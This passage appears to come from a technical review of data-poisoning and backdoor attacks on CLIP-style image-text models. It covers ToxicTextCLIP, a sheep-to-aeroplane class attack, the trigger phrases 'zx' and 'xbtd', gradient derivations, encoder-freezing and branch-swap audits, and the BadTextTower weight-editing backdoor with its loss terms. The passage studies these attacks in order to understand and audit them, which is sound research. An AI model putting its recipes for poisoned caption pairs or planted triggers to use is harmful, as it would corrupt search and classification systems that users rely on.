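| YFCC | ToxicTextCLIP | 22 of 24 | 91.67% | 9.02% |

These are all classification results. The success rate is Hit@1 for an image query over a list of labels, and ordinary accuracy is the share of normal images the model classifies correctly. Yao and colleagues also describe a retrieval version of the attack, in which a text about the false class returns the chosen image, but they don't report Hit@K for it.

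The rows for existing captions partly fill the gap that Yang and colleagues left. When the image is the query, the same kind of false pair also changes the result for about two images in three. However, the models were trained from scratch, so the rate might be different after fine-tuning.

With only 24 images, the exact percentages mean little. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, estimates that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two attacks about 1% of the time on CC3M and about 7% of the time on YFCC. The improvement is therefore fairly convincing on CC3M and less certain on YFCC. The models were also weak. The clean YFCC model misclassified 89% of normal images, and a stronger model might have clearer associations for the false captions to overcome.

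Both stages of ToxicTextCLIP seem to help. On CC3M, removing either one reduced the success rate to between 83% and 88%, or 20 to 21 images out of 24. Yao and colleagues' text and table are inconsistent about which removal gave which figure, so the CC3M results don't show which stage matters more. On YFCC, the attack succeeded on 20 images without the ranking stage and 19 without the generation stage, a difference too small to show which matters more.

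The variety of the captions mattered at least as much. With ordinary beam search and no filter to remove similar captions, the CC3M attack succeeded on 18 images. Diverse beam search raised this to 20, and adding the filter raised it to 23. This fits Carlini and Terzis's argument that a varied set of captions makes it easier for training to move the image than to move every caption.

On CC3M, half of the attacks had already succeeded by the second epoch, when the model had seen each false pair only about twice.

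Yao and colleagues did not compare ToxicTextCLIP with captions made from CLIP's templates, such as "A photo of a refrigerator", which Carlini and Terzis had already proposed. These captions have no distracting background, so an attacker could use them to avoid the problem of borrowed captions. It is therefore unclear how much of ToxicTextCLIP's advantage comes from choosing good backgrounds and how much from avoiding bad ones. An attacker might still prefer ToxicTextCLIP, because dozens of template sentences attached to one picture would be easy to notice.

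Other researchers have had mixed results with the method. Xiang and colleagues found little effect in their 2026 audit, although they started from OpenAI's pretrained model instead of training from scratch. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a 93.1% attack score before applying any defence. Yao and colleagues tested only English captions, and they caution that the attack may work differently on specialised material such as medical or satellite images.

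### Triggers in text queries

Yao and colleagues also used their captions to plant backdoors, and for this attack they did measure retrieval. The attacker wanted any text query containing a trigger to return pictures of boats. The two triggers were the rare word "zx" and the sentence "Please return high-quality results."

To build the false pairs, the attacker takes photographs of boats, attaches captions about other things, and adds the trigger to the end of each caption. The captions describe many unrelated subjects but have the trigger in common, so the model should learn to associate boats with the trigger and not with any of those subjects. For the word trigger, the researchers used 20 boat images with five captions each, or 100 false pairs in a million. For the sentence trigger, they used 50 boat images.

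They tested the models by adding the trigger to captions from MS-COCO and searching for images. The comparison attack used the same triggers with randomly chosen captions.

| Dataset | Trigger | Hit@1, random captions | Hit@1, ToxicTextCLIP | Hit@10, random captions | Hit@10, ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Word | 72.13% | 92.66% | 98.44% | 100% |
| CC3M | Sentence | 64.41% | 98.68% | 96.05% | 100% |
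| YFCC | Word | 50.47% | 70.62% | 95.09% | 96.05% |
| YFCC | Sentence | 67.04% | 79.10% | 94.54% | 96.99% |

Without an attack, Hit@1 was 0.38% and Hit@10 was 5.84%, so even random captions produced a strong backdoor. With either method, a user who looked at ten results would nearly always see a boat. ToxicTextCLIP's main advantage was that it ranked a boat first more often.

These scores are much higher at the top of the ranking than those of Yang and colleagues, whose attack on sheep searches had a Hit@1 of 28%, but the tasks are quite different. A trigger is a fixed string that rarely or never appears in normal captions, so few or no correct examples conflict with what the attack teaches the model. Yang and colleagues had to change the results for ordinary descriptions of sheep, which the model had already learned to match with pictures of sheep.

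The trigger results come from text queries that return images, so their high Hit@1 adds no evidence about image queries that return captions.

### Changing the image as well

An attacker who controls both halves of a pair could alter the image as well as the caption. Yao and colleagues tested this with MetaPoison, an earlier method that makes small changes to the pixels of training images without changing their labels. In these tests, which again measured classification, MetaPoison alone had a success rate of 27.45%. Also replacing the text with captions from ToxicTextCLIP raised the rate to 35.19%.

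The false captions helped, but the combined attack still succeeded far less often than ToxicTextCLIP alone, which reached 91.67% and 95.83% in the main experiments. The settings may have been different. Yao and colleagues do not state how many images they used for the combined test, and neither of that test's percentages is possible with 24 images. They also don't report results for ToxicTextCLIP alone under the same conditions. The test therefore shows that false captions can strengthen an attack on images, but it doesn't show that changing the images strengthens an attack through captions.

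They also combined the captions with a visual backdoor from Carlini and Terzis, whose trigger is a small patch on the image. This time they measured retrieval, and Hit@1 rose from 79.27% to 85.73%. They do not say whether the patched images were the queries or part of the gallery, so the result could be for either image-to-text or text-to-image search.

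## Why one false pair moves both encoders

The same kind of false pair can redirect both text queries and image queries because training on it moves the embeddings of its image and its caption at the same time. The gradient of the loss determines how strongly each embedding is moved. It points in the direction that would increase the loss fastest, and training moves the embedding the opposite way.

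### The gradient

Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image i, $v_j$ the embedding of caption j, and $s_{ij}=u_i\cdot v_j$ their cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ is the inverse of the number $t$ in the loss given earlier. Two sets of probabilities describe how the model matches the batch:

$$
p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}
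$$

Both are softmax functions, which turn a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1: $p_{ij}$ over the N captions and $q_{ij}$ over the N images. The symmetric loss is then

$$
\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log p_{ii}+\log q_{ii}\right)
$$

The loss depends on the embeddings only through their similarities, so the first step is to differentiate it with respect to one similarity, $s_{ij}$. Only two terms contain it. The term $-\log p_{ii}$ contributes $(p_{ij}-\delta_{ij})/\tau$ and the term $-\log q_{jj}$ contributes $(q_{ij}-\delta_{ij})/\tau$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the image and caption come from the same pair and 0 otherwise. Together they give

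$$
\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}}=\frac{1}{2N\tau}\left(p_{ij}+q_{ij}-2\delta_{ij}\right)
$$

The derivative of $s_{ij}$ with respect to $v_j$ is simply $u_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient for a caption is

$$
\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j}=\frac{1}{2N\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_{ij}+q_{ij}-2\delta_{ij}\right)u_i
$$

and the gradient for an image has the same form:

$$
\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i}=\frac{1}{2N\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(p_{ij}+q_{ij}-2\delta_{ij}\right)v_j
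$$

*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the equivalent formula for a one-directional loss. *UniCon* (Sui, Wang and Do, 2026) proves a more general version for a family of contrastive losses.

The caption's gradient is a weighted sum of image embeddings, and the image's gradient is a weighted sum of caption embeddings, so each encoder learns entirely from the other's output. The coefficient in brackets is negative for a matched image and caption, which training pulls together, and positive for an unmatched pair, which training pushes apart. Because the same coefficient appears in both formulas, a false pair pulls equally hard on its image and its caption. Any difference in how far the two move comes from the other items in the batch.

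### An example with two pairs

This illustrative example uses two-dimensional embeddings, a batch of two pairs and a temperature of 1. An attacker has paired an aeroplane image at (0, 1) with a sheep caption at (1, 0). The other pair correctly matches a sheep image with a second sheep caption, both at (1, 0).

Both captions are in the same place, so each image gives them a probability of 0.5. Each caption gives the sheep image a probability of 0.731 and the aeroplane image 0.269. The coefficients $p_{ij}+q_{ij}-2\delta_{ij}$ are then:

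| Image | False sheep caption | Clean sheep caption |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −1.231 | 0.769 |
| Sheep | 1.231 | −0.769 |

The training step is each coefficient multiplied by $1/(2N\tau)$, which is 1/4 here, with the sign reversed. With a learning rate of 1, the false caption moves 0.308 towards the aeroplane image. The clean caption moves 0.192 away from it, because the aeroplane is an unmatched image for that caption. The aeroplane image moves only 0.116 towards the captions, because the false caption pulls it by 0.308 and the clean caption, in the same place, pushes it back by 0.192.

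These figures leave out the part of each step that points along the embedding, because it only changes the vector's length, which the model scales back to one. For the sheep image, the whole step points along the embedding, so the embedding does not turn at first.

If the two captions have identical wording, the text encoder must give them the same embedding, so it cannot move one towards the aeroplane and the other away. The two steps add up to a net movement of 0.116 towards the aeroplane, which means the correct pair has weakened the attack but not stopped it.

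With only these two pairs, the shared caption would turn until it was equally similar to both images, where the pushes and pulls would cancel. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) considers nearly the same case, two images with one caption, and concludes that all three embeddings would end up at the same point. But the loss it analyses depends only on the difference between the two images' distances from the caption, so equal distances are enough to minimise it. In a search, the sheep and the aeroplane would tie, much like the mixture of the two that the Flickr-PASCAL scores suggest.

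### How real training differs

CLIP's temperature started at 0.07, not 1. At 0.07, the false caption in the example would move 5.36 towards the aeroplane, the clean caption 1.79 away from it, and the aeroplane image 3.57 towards the captions. The learning rate scales down all three movements, so their proportions matter more than their sizes. The image would move two thirds as far as the false caption, compared with three eighths at a temperature of 1.

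*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) shows that a low temperature also concentrates the loss's penalty on the unmatched items most similar to the item in question. At extremely low temperatures, the penalty concentrates on only the nearest one or two.

Real batches are much larger. Carlini and Terzis, for example, used 1,024 pairs. In *Dynamically Scaled Temperature in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023), the derivative for the matched similarity is as large as those for all the unmatched similarities combined. Repulsion is therefore not larger in total, although *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) argues that it dominates in such batches because each matched pair faces N − 1 unmatched items. The pull of a false pair acts on one image and one caption, while the opposing pushes are spread over the batch.

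The example is also unrealistic because a real caption's embedding does not lie exactly on top of its image's embedding. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, and *Mind the Gap* (2022) puts the distance between their centres at 0.82. When Yang and colleagues embedded their training data with a clean CLIP model, the correct pairs had cosine similarities of around 0.25 and the false pairs around 0.15.

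At CLIP's lowest permitted temperature, 0.01, that difference of 0.1 has a large effect. Suppose a batch of 128 has one false pair, every correct pair has a similarity of 0.25, and every other combination has 0.15. The model gives each correct match a probability of 0.994, so its coefficient is only −0.011. The false match gets a probability of 1 in 128 and a coefficient of −1.98. The false pair pulls about 170 times as hard as any correct pair, and harder than all 127 of them together. Real similarities vary, and many correct pairs have close rivals that keep their coefficients larger, so the actual imbalance is probably much smaller. But the calculation suggests why fine-tuning is so vulnerable. A pretrained model has little left to learn from the correct pairs, so most of them change it only slightly, while false pairs produce large errors.

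When training starts from scratch, the model has not yet learned the correct pairs either, so false pairs lose this advantage. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023, a different team from the one behind the sheep attack) describes this stage. Correct pairs about the same subject resemble one another, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. The gradients of false pairs are not well aligned with these, and the similarity between the image and caption in a false pair grows more slowly at first. The delay can be short. In one run in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024), 0.01% of the pairs were false, and after one epoch they could no longer be separated from the correct pairs by similarity.

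### How the effect reaches new captions and images

The gradient formulas describe only the captions and images in the batch. But training can't move an embedding directly. It changes the encoder's parameters, and the encoder uses the same parameters for every input. For a small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, the embedding of a new caption $c$ changes by approximately

$$
\Delta g(c)\approx-\eta\sum_{j}K(c,c_j)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j},\qquad K(c,c_j)=J(c)\,J(c_j)^{\top}
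$$

Here $g$ is the text encoder, $c_j$ is the j-th caption in the batch, and $J(c)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the caption's embedding with respect to the parameters. $K$ is large if changing the same parameters moves the two captions' embeddings in the same way. This is probably true of "A lamb in a field" and "sheep on a hillside", so a step that moves one towards aeroplanes will usually move the other too. A caption about a sofa should move much less. The same formula holds for the image encoder, with images in place of captions.

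*Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) makes this effect easier to calculate by using linear encoders, which only multiply their inputs by a matrix. Training then depends on a single table of associations between image features and text features, called a cross-covariance matrix. Every matched pair adds the product of its features to this table, even if the pair is incorrect, and the unmatched combinations subtract theirs.

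For the simplest loss they study, a false pair contributes to the score of a new image and caption in proportion to the similarity between the two images multiplied by the similarity between the two captions. This ignores the subtracted terms and the limit on how many patterns the encoders can store. Suppose an unseen aeroplane image has a similarity of 0.8 to the poisoned image, and an unseen sheep caption has a similarity of 0.9 to the false caption. The false pair then raises their score by 0.72 times as much as it raises its own. If the new caption is about dogs and has a similarity of 0.1, the factor falls to 0.08.

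Sui and colleagues extend the analysis to a class of non-linear encoders built from kernels, functions that measure how alike two inputs are. The score of an unseen pair again depends on how much its image resembles the training images and how much its caption resembles the training captions. CLIP's encoders are deep networks trained in many small steps, so these results do not describe them exactly, but they explain how the class attack could work on captions and photographs that were both new to the model. They also fit the attack's success on PASCAL after poisoning with Visual Genome, a similar collection.

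### How correct pairs resist

In the two-pair example, the clean caption resisted the false pair because both were in the same batch. On Flickr-PASCAL, false pairs and labelled correct sheep pairs were both so rare that only about a tenth of the batches with a false pair would also have had a labelled correct sheep pair. Most of the resistance must therefore come from other batches, which update the same parameters. Correct sheep pairs pull sheep captions back towards photographs of sheep, and correct aeroplane pairs pull aeroplane photographs back towards captions about aeroplanes.

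The image's starting position also matters. *Better Safe than Sorry* argues that a cat photograph is harder to attach to captions about planes if the model already places it close to other cats. The attack has to pull the photograph away from that group, and every step that keeps the group together makes this harder.

Encoders can learn the right features even when many pairs are wrong, if the errors are random. Nakada and colleagues prove this for their linear encoders, provided that a fixed share of the pairs is correct and there is enough data. They also tested non-linear encoders on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, each set divided into ten classes, and paired the digits with the clothing by class. They then removed each correct pair and added each wrong pair with the same probability. At a probability of 0.2, there would be about 20,000 correct pairs and 45,000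 wrong ones, yet the model still matched 62.8% of test items to the right class, compared with 68.4% at a probability of 0.1. At 0.3, accuracy fell to 15.9%, not far above the 10% expected by chance.

A targeted attack needs far fewer errors because it repeats the same one. In the test with a probability of 0.2, the wrong pairs were spread over 90 combinations of classes. Each wrong combination had about 500 pairs and each correct one still had about 2,000, so the right association was four times as common as any particular wrong one. In the sheep attack, all the false pairs reinforced the same wrong association, so their number relative to the correct sheep pairs probably mattered more than their tiny share of the whole training set.

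### Why one encoder is enough

A retrieval system ranks items by cosine similarity, so only the relative positions of images and captions matter. The same is true of the loss, which depends only on the temperature and the products of image and text embeddings (Yaras, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*). Rotating all the embeddings together would change neither the loss nor any search result.

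In the example, turning the sheep caption 10 degrees towards the aeroplane image raises their similarity from 0 to 0.17, and turning the image 10 degrees towards the caption has the same effect. An attack can therefore work through either encoder. If the victim freezes the text encoder, so that training cannot change it, the image gradient still contains the fixed caption embeddings and still pulls the aeroplane image towards them. Likewise, freezing the image encoder leaves the caption's gradient in place. Yang and colleagues confirmed by experiment that the attack succeeds with either encoder frozen.

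The side effects, however, depend on whether the caption or the image turns. If the sheep caption turns towards aeroplanes, it also turns slightly away from the sheep image and may come closer to other pictures near the aeroplanes. If the aeroplane image turns instead, the sheep image keeps its score, but the aeroplane may start to appear in searches for subjects close to sheep, such as goats.

A dual encoder uses the same similarity for both search directions, a symmetry that models that generate their output lack. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) attacked unified autoregressive models, which produce text and images piece by piece in one sequence. To make a trigger word produce a manipulated image followed by a manipulated text, they used two kinds of poisoned pair, one linking the trigger to the image and another linking that image to the text. In one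 test, this changed both outputs in 48% of attempts on one model and 90% on another. When they replaced the image-to-text link with a direct link from the trigger to the text, the rates fell to 15% and 23%.

### What the gradient cannot predict

The gradient formulas hold for any dual encoder trained with this loss, but they only give the gradients for the embeddings. How the parameters change as a result also depends on the networks and the optimiser. Yang and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so an embedding gradient three times as large may not produce three times the change. How far the effect spreads also depends on which inputs the encoder treats as similar, and researchers can only find this out by testing new captions and images.

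We also can't use the two-pair example to predict which encoder will change more. The false caption moved nearly three times as far as the aeroplane image in that example, but in the models that Yang and colleagues poisoned, the image embeddings changed more than the text embeddings.

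## Which encoder carries the damage

Yang and colleagues concluded that poisoning changes image embeddings more than text embeddings, but found the opposite when they repeated the measurement on one dataset. Even a consistent result would not show which encoder causes the wrong image to be retrieved, because an embedding can change a lot without affecting a ranking.

Two other tests are more direct. Researchers can freeze one encoder while a model trains on poisoned data, to see whether the other encoder can learn the attack alone. They can also do a branch swap, which replaces one encoder in a trained poisoned model with a clean one, and check whether the attack still works.

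### Training one encoder at a time

Yang and colleagues repeated their class attack with the text encoder frozen, the image encoder frozen, and both frozen. Every test used captions to search a gallery of images. The Flickr-PASCAL scores below are averages of five runs, while the MS-COCO scores come from one.

| Dataset | Encoders that trained | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | Hit@20 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
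| Flickr-PASCAL | Both | 0.208 | 0.861 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 2.44 |
| Flickr-PASCAL | Image only | 0.130 | 0.834 | 0.955 | 0.994 | 2.82 |
| Flickr-PASCAL | Text only | 0.251 | 0.754 | 0.883 | 0.962 | 3.78 |
| Flickr-PASCAL | Neither | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 83.6 |
| MS-COCO | Both | 0.012 | 0.212 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 15.3 |
| MS-COCO | Image only | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.460 | 0.780 | 17.6 |
| MS-COCO | Text only | 0.032 | 0.280 | 0.500 | 0.748 | 23.2 |
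| MS-COCO | Neither | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.140 | 0.252 | 126.7 |

Either encoder can learn the attack without the other. On Flickr-PASCAL, training only the image encoder put an aeroplane image in the top ten results for 95.5% of sheep captions, almost the same as training both. Training only the text encoder did so for 88.3%. Freezing one encoder to save computing time therefore gives a developer little protection against the attack.

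Image training gave the better MinRank, but text training put an aeroplane in first place almost twice as often. Text training also left the highest-ranked aeroplane below tenth place more often, which worsened its average rank. With text training, the highest-ranked aeroplane came first for 25% of captions, in places two to five for 50%, in places six to ten for 13%, and lower for 12%. With image training, the shares were 13%, 70%, 12% and just under 5%.

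A user who looks only at the top result would notice the attack more after text training, but one who scans the first ten results would see an aeroplane more reliably after image training.

MS-COCO shows a similar pattern. With text training, a dog image ranked first for 8 of the 250 boat captions and in the top five for 70, compared with 2 and 49 with image training. Image training was ahead in the top twenty, with 195 captions to 187. The difference in first places could easily be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the larger difference on Flickr-PASCAL.

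Yang and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but the reason may be geometric. Suppose a sheep caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the best sheep photograph and 0.15 to an aeroplane photograph (these values are invented). If the image encoder learns the attack, the aeroplane might rise to 0.27 while the sheep stays at 0.30, leaving the aeroplane just behind. If the text encoder learns it, the caption's own embedding moves, which can change its similarity to both photographs. The aeroplane might again rise to 0.27, but the sheep might fall to 0.25, putting the aeroplane first.

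The failures may come from how MinRank works. It counts only the best-ranked of the 25 aeroplanes in the gallery, so after image training the attack can succeed even if some aeroplanes barely moved. After text training, the result depends on one caption, and if the attack did not generalise to its wording, all 25 aeroplanes stay far from it. Yang and colleagues did not test the opposite direction, where one photograph is used to search many captions, and there the text encoder might have this advantage instead.

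They used paired t-tests to compare the models within each of the five runs. They report that every comparison was significant at the 5% level except Hit@1 for training both encoders against training only the image encoder (p = 0.17). This can't include every score, because three of the models found an aeroplane in the top fifty for every caption in every run, which leaves no difference to test. But the difference between image and text training is large compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviations were 0.007 and 0.041 for Hit@1, and 0.22 and 0.18 for MinRank.

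The model with both encoders frozen is the original CLIP, so it should score the same every time on the same test items. But its MinRank averaged 83.6 with a standard deviation of 20, compared with 47.9 in an earlier single run. The test items therefore probably changed between runs. If so, the pattern holds for more than one selection of captions and images, which makes it more convincing.

Freezing one encoder shows what the other can learn on its own, but not how much of the attack each learns when both train. Changing either the caption's or the image's embedding reduces the same loss, so one encoder might learn most of the attack because it adapts faster. A branch swap on the jointly trained model could show how much each encoder learned, but Yang and colleagues did not run one.

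### How far the embeddings move

Yang and colleagues measured how far poisoning moved the embeddings. They fine-tuned one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, embedded the same test items with both, and averaged the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each item's two embeddings. A distance of 0 means that an item's embedding points the same way in both models.

In the main comparison, the images moved further than the captions on both datasets. A repeat of the test used one caption per image, because the original five might have affected the result. The original Flickr-PASCAL comparison was also run five times.

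| Test | Text distance | Image distance |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL, one caption per image | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| MS-COCO, one caption per image | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| Flickr-PASCAL, mean of five runs | 0.103 | 0.094 |

In the five-run test, the captions moved further than the images (paired t-test, p = 0.0071), which contradicts the main comparison. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude in the appendix that text changes more after poisoning, but in the main text they still say that the image encoder changes more. The version published at ICML contains the same contradiction. In its abstract, they make only the safer claim that the effect of poisoning differs between images and text.

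For Flickr-PASCAL, the five-run result deserves more weight than the test with one caption per image. The five runs had standard deviations of 0.0025 for text and 0.0033 for images, about the size of the 0.003 gap in the one-caption test, so that gap could be noise. The gap of 0.017 on MS-COCO is harder to dismiss, but there are no repeated runs to check it against. Which encoder moves further may depend on the dataset. The differences are small in any case, with the five-run distances corresponding to turns of about 26 degrees for text and 25 degrees for images.

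More seriously, these distances mostly measure something other than the attack. Only 5% of the Flickr-PASCAL test captions are about sheep. If poisoning had rotated the embedding of every sheep caption by 90 degrees and left the others unchanged, the average text distance would be 0.05, about half of what Yang and colleagues found. Much of the movement must therefore have been in captions about other subjects.

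Some of this could be damage that spread from the false pairs. But two models trained on the same clean data would also differ if they saw the batches in a different order, and Yang and colleagues did not measure that difference. The runs with one caption per image suggest it could be large. Those runs had a fifth as many pairs, so each epoch had about a fifth as many training steps, and the embeddings moved less than half as far. Yet the attack on Flickr-PASCAL was about as strong as before. Comparing two clean models, with separate results for sheep captions and aeroplane images, would distinguish the effect of the attack from ordinary variation.

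The same distance may also not mean the same thing for text as for images. Yang and colleagues found that CLIP's image embeddings are more spread out and form clearer groups by class, while its text embeddings overlap. Suppose two random captions are 0.3 apart and two random images are 0.5 apart (again, invented values). A movement of 0.1 is then a third of the usual distance between captions but only a fifth of the usual distance between images, so it could disrupt the order of the captions more. Dividing each movement by the typical distance within its modality would make the comparison fairer.

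Even a corrected distance would not measure direction. Moving a sheep caption 0.1 towards aeroplanes helps the attacker, but moving it the same distance towards goats does not. If every embedding in the poisoned model rotated together, both distances would increase but no search result would change.

What matters for retrieval is how the similarity between a sheep caption and an aeroplane image changes. Let $u$ and $v$ be the image and caption embeddings in the clean model, and $u'$ and $v'$ the same embeddings in the poisoned model. The change in their similarity has three parts:

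$$
u'\cdot v'-u\cdot v=(u'-u)\cdot v+u\cdot(v'-v)+(u'-u)\cdot(v'-v)
$$

The first part is the change from replacing only the image encoder, the second is the change from replacing only the text encoder, and the last is the extra change that appears only when both are poisoned. A branch swap measures the same thing with success rates instead of similarities. It requires the two models to use roughly the same coordinates, which is more likely if both started from the same pretrained weights.

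### Swapping encoders in finished models

Xiang and colleagues used branch swaps in their 2026 audit of CLIP backdoors. They call their method Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation (DIFE), where an interface is a way of using a CLIP model. Some systems use only the model's image embeddings, for example to train a separate image classifier. Others use only its text embeddings, and search engines use the similarity between the two kinds of embedding.

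For each combination of attack and interface, Xiang and colleagues specify which part of CLIP the system reads, how the trigger enters and what counts as success. If the trigger can't enter or success has no meaning for that system, they mark the test as not applicable instead of scoring it as zero. For example, a text trigger can't affect a system that accepts only images.

The study reproduced five attacks on CLIP ViT-B/32, starting from OpenAI's pretrained weights. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Three attacks use a visual trigger, a patch on the image that makes the model assign the attacker's class. These are BadEncoder, the contrastive poisoning attack of Carlini and Terzis, and one of two attacks called BadCLIP. The fourth is ToxicTextCLIP, and the fifth is the other BadCLIP, which combines a visual trigger with a trained text prompt.

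The table gives results for four of these attacks and for BadTextTower, a backdoor that Xiang and colleagues built themselves. The last four columns give the scores for the branch swaps. The success measure varies between attacks, so these scores are comparable only within a row.

| Attack | Classifier on image features | Image-text retrieval | Both encoders clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
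|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
| BadCLIP (visual trigger) | 0.9992 | 0.0001 | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 1.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | Not applicable | 0.0009 | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| BadTextTower | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.9910 | 0.9910 |

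To decide which encoder carries an attack, Xiang and colleagues calculate how much of the full effect each poisoned encoder produces alone. For the image encoder, this share is

$$
\frac{a_{10}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}}
$$

where $a_{00}$ is the success rate with two clean encoders, $a_{10}$ the rate with only the image encoder poisoned, and $a_{11}$ the rate with both poisoned. For the visual BadCLIP attack, the share is 0.9001 divided by 0.9002, or 0.9999. Xiang and colleagues name an encoder as the carrier if its share is above 0.70 and at least 0.20 higher than any alternative. They also require the full effect to be at least 0.05, since the share means little when there is almost no effect to divide.

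The three visual backdoors are in the image encoder. Replacing the text encoder with a clean one leaves them intact, while replacing the image encoder reduces their success rate to about 10%, which is chance with ten classes. This is expected, because only the image encoder receives the patch. The result therefore can't be extended to Yang and colleagues' attack, which has no trigger and changes ordinary captions as well as photographs.

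Xiang and colleagues tested the BadCLIP attack that uses a trained prompt by removing its components one at a time, because a branch swap would not explain it. The attack always succeeded with both the prompt and the visual trigger, but removing either one reduced its success rate to chance. The attack depends on the prompt and trigger together, so a single score for the image encoder or the text encoder would be misleading.

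### From 1.0 to 0.0001

The three visual backdoors that scored almost 1.0 on image features scored 0.0001 in image-text retrieval. Xiang and colleagues conclude that an attack's success on its original task doesn't show how dangerous the model is in other systems. This warning is useful to anyone who reuses a model, but the drop needs careful interpretation.

These backdoors can affect comparisons between images and text. They also scored almost 1.0 in zero-shot classification, where the query was an image with the trigger patch and the gallery contained ten category descriptions. Xiang and colleagues mainly discuss retrieval as search by text query, and a text query can't contain a patch. If the gallery images had no patch either, nothing would have activated the backdoor.

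Their description of the retrieval test does not settle this, because it allows a trigger in either the image or the text and several measures of success. Yao and colleagues got a very different result when they used the same type of patch in a retrieval task, with a Hit@1 of 79% even before they added their own captions. The 0.0001 probably reflects a search in which the trigger played no part, and it would be unwise to treat it as the success rate of visual backdoors in every image-text search.

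### The weak result for ToxicTextCLIP

The audit found no stable effect for ToxicTextCLIP in either encoder. All four branch-swap scores were between 0.0009 and 0.0013, and the fully poisoned model scored slightly lower than the clean one. Xiang and colleagues take this as evidence that poisoning captions does not give an attacker control of the text encoder.

But Xiang and colleagues' reproduction barely worked. A target reached the top five for only 7.5% of queries with the trigger, whereas Yao and colleagues reported a target in first place for 71% to 99%. Xiang and colleagues tried seven other settings and raised the figure to 21.5% by doubling both the poisoning rate and the number of epochs. Tripling the poisoning rate alone gave only 8.5%, and doubling the epochs alone made no difference. Because the attack mostly failed, swapping branches gives little evidence about which encoder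 would carry a successful caption attack.

One of the follow-up tests also left almost no room for ToxicTextCLIP's score to rise. Xiang and colleagues gave the model short lists of candidates and checked whether the trigger moved a target to the top. A target was already first in 98.5% of the lists without the trigger, so the attack could have added at most 1.5 percentage points. With the trigger, the figure fell to 96.0%. BadTextTower started from 3.5% on its version of this test, so its score could rise much further.

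A search of MS-COCO images gives better evidence that the reproduced attack was weak. Adding the trigger to 200 queries did not increase the number that returned a target first, and only one more query returned a target in the top five.

The setups were also quite different. Yao and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the false captions had few established associations to override. Xiang and colleagues started from OpenAI's pretrained CLIP and ran the branch swaps on CIFAR-10, which has little in common with the captioned photographs in the original retrieval tests.

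Pretraining alone probably does not explain the failure, because Yang and colleagues poisoned the same pretrained ViT-B/32 model, and the earlier gradient calculation suggests that false pairs should be especially influential during fine-tuning. The poisoning rate doesn't explain it either. Xiang and colleagues' rate of 0.1% to 0.3% was higher than the roughly 0.01% used for Yao and colleagues' word trigger, although a smaller training set could have meant fewer false pairs in total. The learning rate, the choice of captions or another detail of the reproduction may have mattered more. A branch swap on one of Yao and colleagues' original models would be a much better test.

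### A backdoor placed in the text encoder

Xiang and colleagues built BadTextTower to show that an attack can work through the text encoder alone. They froze the image encoder and trained the text encoder to treat a car query containing the trigger word "xbtd" as a query about aeroplanes.

BadTextTower edits the weights of a released model, so it is not data poisoning. The attacker chooses the loss and the encoder to train, which someone who only places false captions on the web cannot do.

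The training loss has three parts:

$$
L=L_1+\alpha L_2+\beta L_3
$$

The first part creates the backdoor by training the model to match aeroplane photographs with the triggered car sentence and moving that sentence's embedding towards that of the normal aeroplane sentence. The second keeps ordinary sentence embeddings and classifications close to those of the original model. The third stops the trigger from making sentences match every kind of image or changing the embeddings of sentences about other subjects. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the second and third parts.

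The movement of the triggered sentence depends on a margin $m$:

$$
\max\big(0,\; m+\cos(v_{\text{trigger}},v_{\text{car}})-\cos(v_{\text{trigger}},v_{\text{plane}})\big)
$$

Suppose the margin is 0.05, and the triggered sentence has a similarity of 0.90 to the plain car sentence and 0.80 to the aeroplane sentence. The penalty is then 0.05 + 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.15. It reaches zero only when the triggered sentence's similarity to the aeroplane sentence is at least 0.05 higher than its similarity to the car sentence.

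On CIFAR-10, the triggered query always returned an aeroplane first (Hit@1 of 1.000). The branch swap showed that the attack was entirely in the text encoder, because it succeeded 99.1% of the time when that encoder was poisoned and 0.1% when it was clean. A system that used only the image embeddings had an attack score of 0.0017. The design practically guaranteed this low score, because the image encoder differed from the original by no more than a rounding error.

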